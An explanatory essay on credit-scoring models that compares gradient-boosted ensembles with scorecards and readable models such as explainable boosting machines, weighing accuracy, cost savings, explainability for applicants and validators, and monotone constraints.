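*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Rida, 2019) compared XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting, with the model a bank was using for car loans. On loans made after the training period, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.80 and the bank's model 0.77. Among the fifth of applicants that XGBoost ranked riskiest, about 86,000 people, 5,157 defaulted, compared with 4,748 in the fifth that the bank's model ranked riskiest. If the bank refused the riskiest fifth, using XGBoost would prevent 409 more defaults and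 turn away 409 fewer good customers. At an assumed loss of $8,000 per default, preventing those defaults would save the bank about $3.3 million.

Some of this gain came from the most useful new variables, which Rida added to the 13 in the existing model. XGBoost also did better with only the original 13, but he shows that comparison in charts without stating the number of defaults. He gave defaulters extra weight in training, so the model's outputs rank applicants but aren't probabilities. The bank would have to recalibrate them before using them to set interest rates.

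Lessmann and colleagues estimated costs by adding the share of good applicants refused to the share of defaulters approved, with the second share multiplied by how many times more a default costs than refusing a good applicant. They tried cost ratios from 2 to 50 and found that the more accurate methods could cut costs substantially. But the formula ignores how many applicants are in each group, so it can exaggerate the saving when defaults are rare.

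Suppose a default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, and both models refuse 20% of good applicants. The old model approves 40% of defaulters and the new one 37%. By the formula, costs fall from 0.2 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.2 to 0.2 + 10 × 0.37 = 3.9, a saving of 7%. But if 500 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are defaulters, it loses 1,900 good customers under either model, and approves 200 defaulters under the old model and 185 under the new one. With the cost of a lost good customer as the unit, its costs fall from 3,900 to 3,750, a saving of 4%.

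Machine learning can also benefit banks by reducing the capital that regulators make them hold against expected risk. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites earlier research by Alonso and Carbo, which found that it could cut this requirement by 12.4% to 17%. For a large bank, that could be worth more than the avoided defaults.

### Whether ensembles can be explained adequately

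Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it. Bücker and colleagues distinguish a bank's data scientists, auditors, regulators, credit officers and customers, and recommend working out what each needs before choosing a method.

| Person | Needs | From a scorecard | From a tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Main reasons | Difference in points from a reference group | Shapley values against a reference group |
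| Applicant who plans to reapply | A change that would win approval | Scoring her again with the change | Scoring her again with the change |
| Credit officer | The factors behind a score, to judge whether to override it | The applicant's points | Attributions, which can hide joint effects |
| Validator | Confidence about how the model treats every kind of applicant | The complete table | Tests on samples of applicants |

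The two columns differ little for the refused applicant. A lender with a scorecard still has to choose whether to compare the applicant with people near the cutoff or with all applicants, and as we saw, this choice can change the leading reason for refusal. Rescoring an applicant works equally well for any model. The FCA's experiment suggests that applicants may gain little from being able to read the model.

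Bücker and colleagues conclude that an opaque model can be explained about as well as a scorecard. They compared the charts for each model side by side but did not test them on credit officers or auditors. The conclusion is least convincing for validators, who can read every entry on a 16-input scorecard in an afternoon. For an opaque model, accumulated local effects and forward differences cover only the applicants the validator tries, so they can miss a strange prediction for a rare combination of inputs.

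Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against explaining opaque models after the fact in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and nobody knows which people those are. An explanation can also be correct but lack the detail to be useful. Rudin adds that an opaque model is hard to combine with facts outside its data, because the person deciding can't tell whether the model already accounts for them.

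Her argument about wrong explanations is strong against methods that fit a simpler model to imitate the original, such as LIME. It is much weaker against forward differences, counterfactuals and interventional Shapley values, because these use the model's own predictions. When a lender rescores an applicant with utilisation of 61%, the result is what the model would decide. The explanation covers only a small part of the model's behaviour, but that is the part the applicant asked about.

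The argument about outside facts applies to many real decisions. Suppose an applicant tells a credit officer that her late payments date from a hospital stay. With a scorecard, the officer can see that she would score 13 points higher without them. With an ensemble, the officer can rescore her without the late payments, but the effect depends on the rest of her file, and the officer can't easily tell whether the score also reflects the same hardship through her card balance.

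Some ensembles are also easy to read. If each of twenty trees tests a different input, twenty small charts describe the whole model, because each tree's effect is the same whatever the other inputs are. Ensembles become hard to read when their trees test several inputs in turn. Most of the newer readable models start from this observation.

### How readable models work

**Penalised logistic tree regression**, which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses small decision trees to find thresholds and puts them into a logistic regression. Trees with one split produce yes-or-no inputs, such as whether utilisation is above 60%. Trees with two splits produce combinations, such as utilisation of 60% or less together with a missed payment. With 20 original inputs, the regression starts with 230 candidates, made up of the inputs themselves, 20 single thresholds and 190 pairs. A penalty on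 the size of the coefficients then reduces most of them to zero.

A small model of this kind might be

log odds = −3.0 + 1.2 (if utilisation is above 60%) + 0.9 (if utilisation is 60% or less and a payment was missed)

The default probability is 4.7% for applicants with low utilisation and no missed payment, 10.9% for those with low utilisation and a missed payment, and 14.2% for anyone with high utilisation. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio, so high utilisation multiplies the odds of default by e^1.2 = 3.32 compared with low utilisation and no missed payment. The reasons for a refusal can be read directly from the formula.

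**An explainable boosting machine** is a boosted tree ensemble in which each tree may use only one input. The software fits a tiny tree on the first input, updates the errors, fits a tree on the second input, and continues around the list, perhaps for ten thousand rounds. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the inputs hardly matters. The software then adds up all the trees for each input, which gives

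log odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a staircase-shaped curve. The two-tree model for utilisation in an earlier section was a miniature version. A curve like this works as a scorecard column with many narrow bins that the software has drawn. Since the contributions simply add up, a lender can find reasons by subtraction, and no joint effect needs dividing. The software can also add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, which it draws as a two-way chart.

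**An additive neural model** has the same formula but uses a small neural network to draw each curve. The curves are smooth, so their slopes are meaningful. If the curve for utilisation u is 1.2/(1 + e^(−10(u − 0.6))), it contributes 1.11 to the log odds of an applicant at 85% and 0.22 for one at 45%, a difference of 0.89. Its slope at 85% is 0.08 per ten points, so the lender can see on the chart that a small cut in utilisation would hardly help the first applicant. Agarwal and colleagues introduced these models in *Neural Additive Models* (2021) and reported accuracy close to that of boosted trees, but they did not test them on predicting loan default.

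A hybrid model starts with a scorecard and corrects it with boosted trees. Kanziga and colleagues fit the trees to the scorecard's errors and give the correction more weight for people whose scorecard probability is close to 50%. For each applicant they report the scorecard's share of the result. If the scorecard gives a probability of 20% and the correction adds 4 percentage points, the share is 20/24 = 83%. They call a prediction fully interpretable if the share is at least 90%, and driven by machine learning if it is below 70%.

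On the Taiwanese card data, the hybrid's AUC was only 0.001 above XGBoost's. Only 6.3% of customers were in the fully interpretable group, and 69.5% of them defaulted. The formula tends to give a larger interpretable share to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default. A borrower with a 60% risk and a 5-point correction has a share of 92%, while one with a 2% risk and a 1-point correction has a share of 67%, despite the smaller correction. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

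They also tested the hybrid on East African survey data, where it predicted whether people had a bank account. Rural respondents fell into the machine learning group 18 percentage points more often than urban ones, and the less educated 32 points more often than the better educated. If these people are less likely to have accounts, the formula alone would produce some of that gap. A lender using a hybrid would still need to check whether some groups get worse explanations.

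### How readable models score

Schwartz and colleagues compared these models on Lending Club loans. They trained the models on loans made through July 2015 and tested them on loans made from August 2015 to December 2018, which is closer to how a lender uses a model than a random split would be.

| Model | AUC with all 87 inputs | AUC with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | not reported |
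| XGBoost | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.674 | 0.672 |

The explainable boosting machine with 20 inputs beat XGBoost with all 87, and gains beyond ten inputs were small. Penalised logistic tree regression did worse than both. Adding up to nine pairs of inputs to the explainable boosting machine improved another accuracy measure by at most 0.4%. One pair made people with high incomes and small loans look riskier than people with low incomes and large ones. The researchers could spot this odd result because the pair had its own chart, whereas a similar pattern in XGBoost could go unnoticed.

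The comparison has some weaknesses. Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune the models extensively, which may have hurt XGBoost more than the others. They kept only loans that had been repaid in full or written off, and the platform closed at the end of 2020. Many loans made in 2018 could therefore be included only if they ended early, and those loans aren't typical. All the models scored poorly, so the data may contain little for a complex model to find.

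The home equity data give a similar result. The best model in the test by Bücker and colleagues was also additive: a logistic regression with a smooth curve for each of 13 inputs. It beat random forests, two versions of boosting and two automated systems that search through many models. The data came from a public contest in explainable machine learning run by FICO, a credit scoring company. The winning team searched for a short set of rules, and a team that included Rudin won another prize with a combination of ten small regressions.

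These results show that readable models can match the accuracy of black-box ones, at least on the tidy tables of a few dozen inputs that credit bureaus supply. There is little evidence for larger datasets. Baesens and colleagues write that several studies found readable methods that lose little accuracy, but their own benchmark includes no explainable boosting machine, additive neural model or penalised tree regression, so it can't show how much of the five-point gap between logistic regression and CatBoost those models would close.

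Bücker and colleagues attribute their scorecard's good result partly to the data's simple structure and partly to careful manual preparation. They expect preparation to become too expensive as lenders add transaction records and other outside data. Explainable boosting machines avoid much of that work because the software draws the curves, but an analyst still has to look at each one. An analyst could do that in a morning for 15 inputs, but probably wouldn't do it for 700.

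### Monotone constraints

A lender can also keep an ensemble and add monotone constraints, described earlier as a fix for reversed signs. These invented figures show why a model might need them.

| Late payments | Borrowers | Defaulters | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 225 | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 24 | 24% |

A tree that splits between two and three late payments gives borrowers with three or more a lower risk, so a borrower with two could improve her score by paying late a third time. The group with three or more has only 100 borrowers, and the six-point dip in its default rate has a standard error of about five points, so the dip could easily be chance. Under a constraint, the software rejects any split on late payments that would give the side with more late payments a lower risk. The last two groups then stay together,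 with a default rate of 144/500 = 28.8%.

Checking each split isn't enough, because later splits in the same tree could undo the effect. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they have missed a payment, and would add 0.6 to the log odds of those who have and subtract 0.2 for those who haven't. XGBoost then keeps every later value on the side with missed payments at or above the midpoint, 0.2, and every later value on the other side at or below it. Whatever the later splits on income or loan size, having missed a payment can't improve an applicant's result in that tree. The same constraint applies to every tree, so it also holds for their sum.

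The constraint barely reduces accuracy in this example. Ranking borrowers by the four separate default rates gives an AUC of 0.6884, and merging the last two groups gives 0.6883. If the dip in the default rate was chance, the constrained model will do better on new borrowers. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, also found that the loss of accuracy was small in most cases. FICO's contest required the risk to move in one direction for some inputs, and Bücker and colleagues achieved this on their scorecard by merging two bins for the time since the last late payment. Their boosted model's predictions were erratic at the extremes of one main input, while those of the more accurate regression with smooth curves moved in one direction throughout.

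A constraint reduces accuracy more when its direction is wrong. The mortgage study described earlier found ranges in which default rose with a property's income, and a constraint that default can only fall as income rises would hide this. Lenders should therefore constrain only inputs whose direction they are sure of, such as missed payments, and leave unconstrained those like the number of open accounts, where both too few and too many can be bad signs.

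Monotone constraints also make attributions safer. Suppose a lender compares a refused applicant with an approved one who has more missed payments, and the model is constrained so that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. Replacing the approved applicant's missed payments with the refused applicant's can't raise the predicted risk, whichever other inputs the lender has already replaced. The Shapley value for missed payments averages the changes from these replacements, so it can't be positive, and a notice based on it can't give missed payments as a reason for refusal. Without the constraint, the value could be positive and the notice could give that reason.

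The guarantee holds only when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If an applicant pays off a card and closes it, her balance falls but so does her total limit, and her score can get worse even if the lender has constrained both inputs correctly. The constraint rules out one kind of mistake, the kind refused applicants would find hardest to accept, but it leaves the model as hard to read as before.

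### Why many lenders keep complex models

According to Schwartz and colleagues, 54% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring or assessing creditworthiness in November 2024, although logistic regression was still the main way to estimate default probabilities. Baesens and colleagues describe boosting, with an explanation method added afterwards, as the standard choice when accuracy is the priority.

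One more AUC point is worth little to a lender with 10,000 applicants but a lot to one with ten million. Less regulated fintech companies already use machine-learned models to win customers, and a bank whose model is worse at spotting risk will attract the borrowers its rivals have refused.

Ensembles also save labour. Rida found that XGBoost worked best when he left missing values alone, whereas a scorecard needs a bin for them. The ensemble of 160 small regressions was much quicker to build than the hand-built model it beat. Tabular foundation models save even more labour because they need no fitting. This could help a lender with a new product and only a few hundred past loans, the sample size at which these models had their largest lead.

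Supporters of readable models have answers to each of these points. A large lender can also afford to build a careful readable model. Time saved in building an ensemble may go into validating, documenting and explaining it to examiners. With a foundation model, the score depends on which past borrowers are in the table, and Baesens and colleagues want research on how much the score changes with individual records and even with the order of the rows. A lender that updates the table every month would have to check that the reasons it gives applicants don't change as a result. A lender that uses an outside company's model still has the same duty to explain its decisions.

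Rudin suspects a commercial motive as well, because a company can sell a secret model more easily than a table that anyone could copy. This motive applies more to vendors than to banks, which mostly build models for their own use and can keep a readable scorecard just as secret.

The European Banking Authority advised banks in 2023 to avoid overly complex models when simpler ones give similar results, according to Schwartz and colleagues. Rudin proposes a similar rule that is easier to check, under which an organisation using an opaque model for important decisions should also publish the accuracy of the best readable one. A lender could do this by holding back its most recent loans, fitting an explainable boosting machine and an unrestricted ensemble to the older ones, and counting how many defaults each would have prevented at the current cutoff. With data like Lending Club's, the readable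 model would probably prevent about as many defaults as the ensemble, or more. With thousands of bank transactions per applicant, the ensemble might prevent enough additional defaults to justify the extra work of validating it, and examiners could then see how much accuracy the bank would lose by switching to the readable model.
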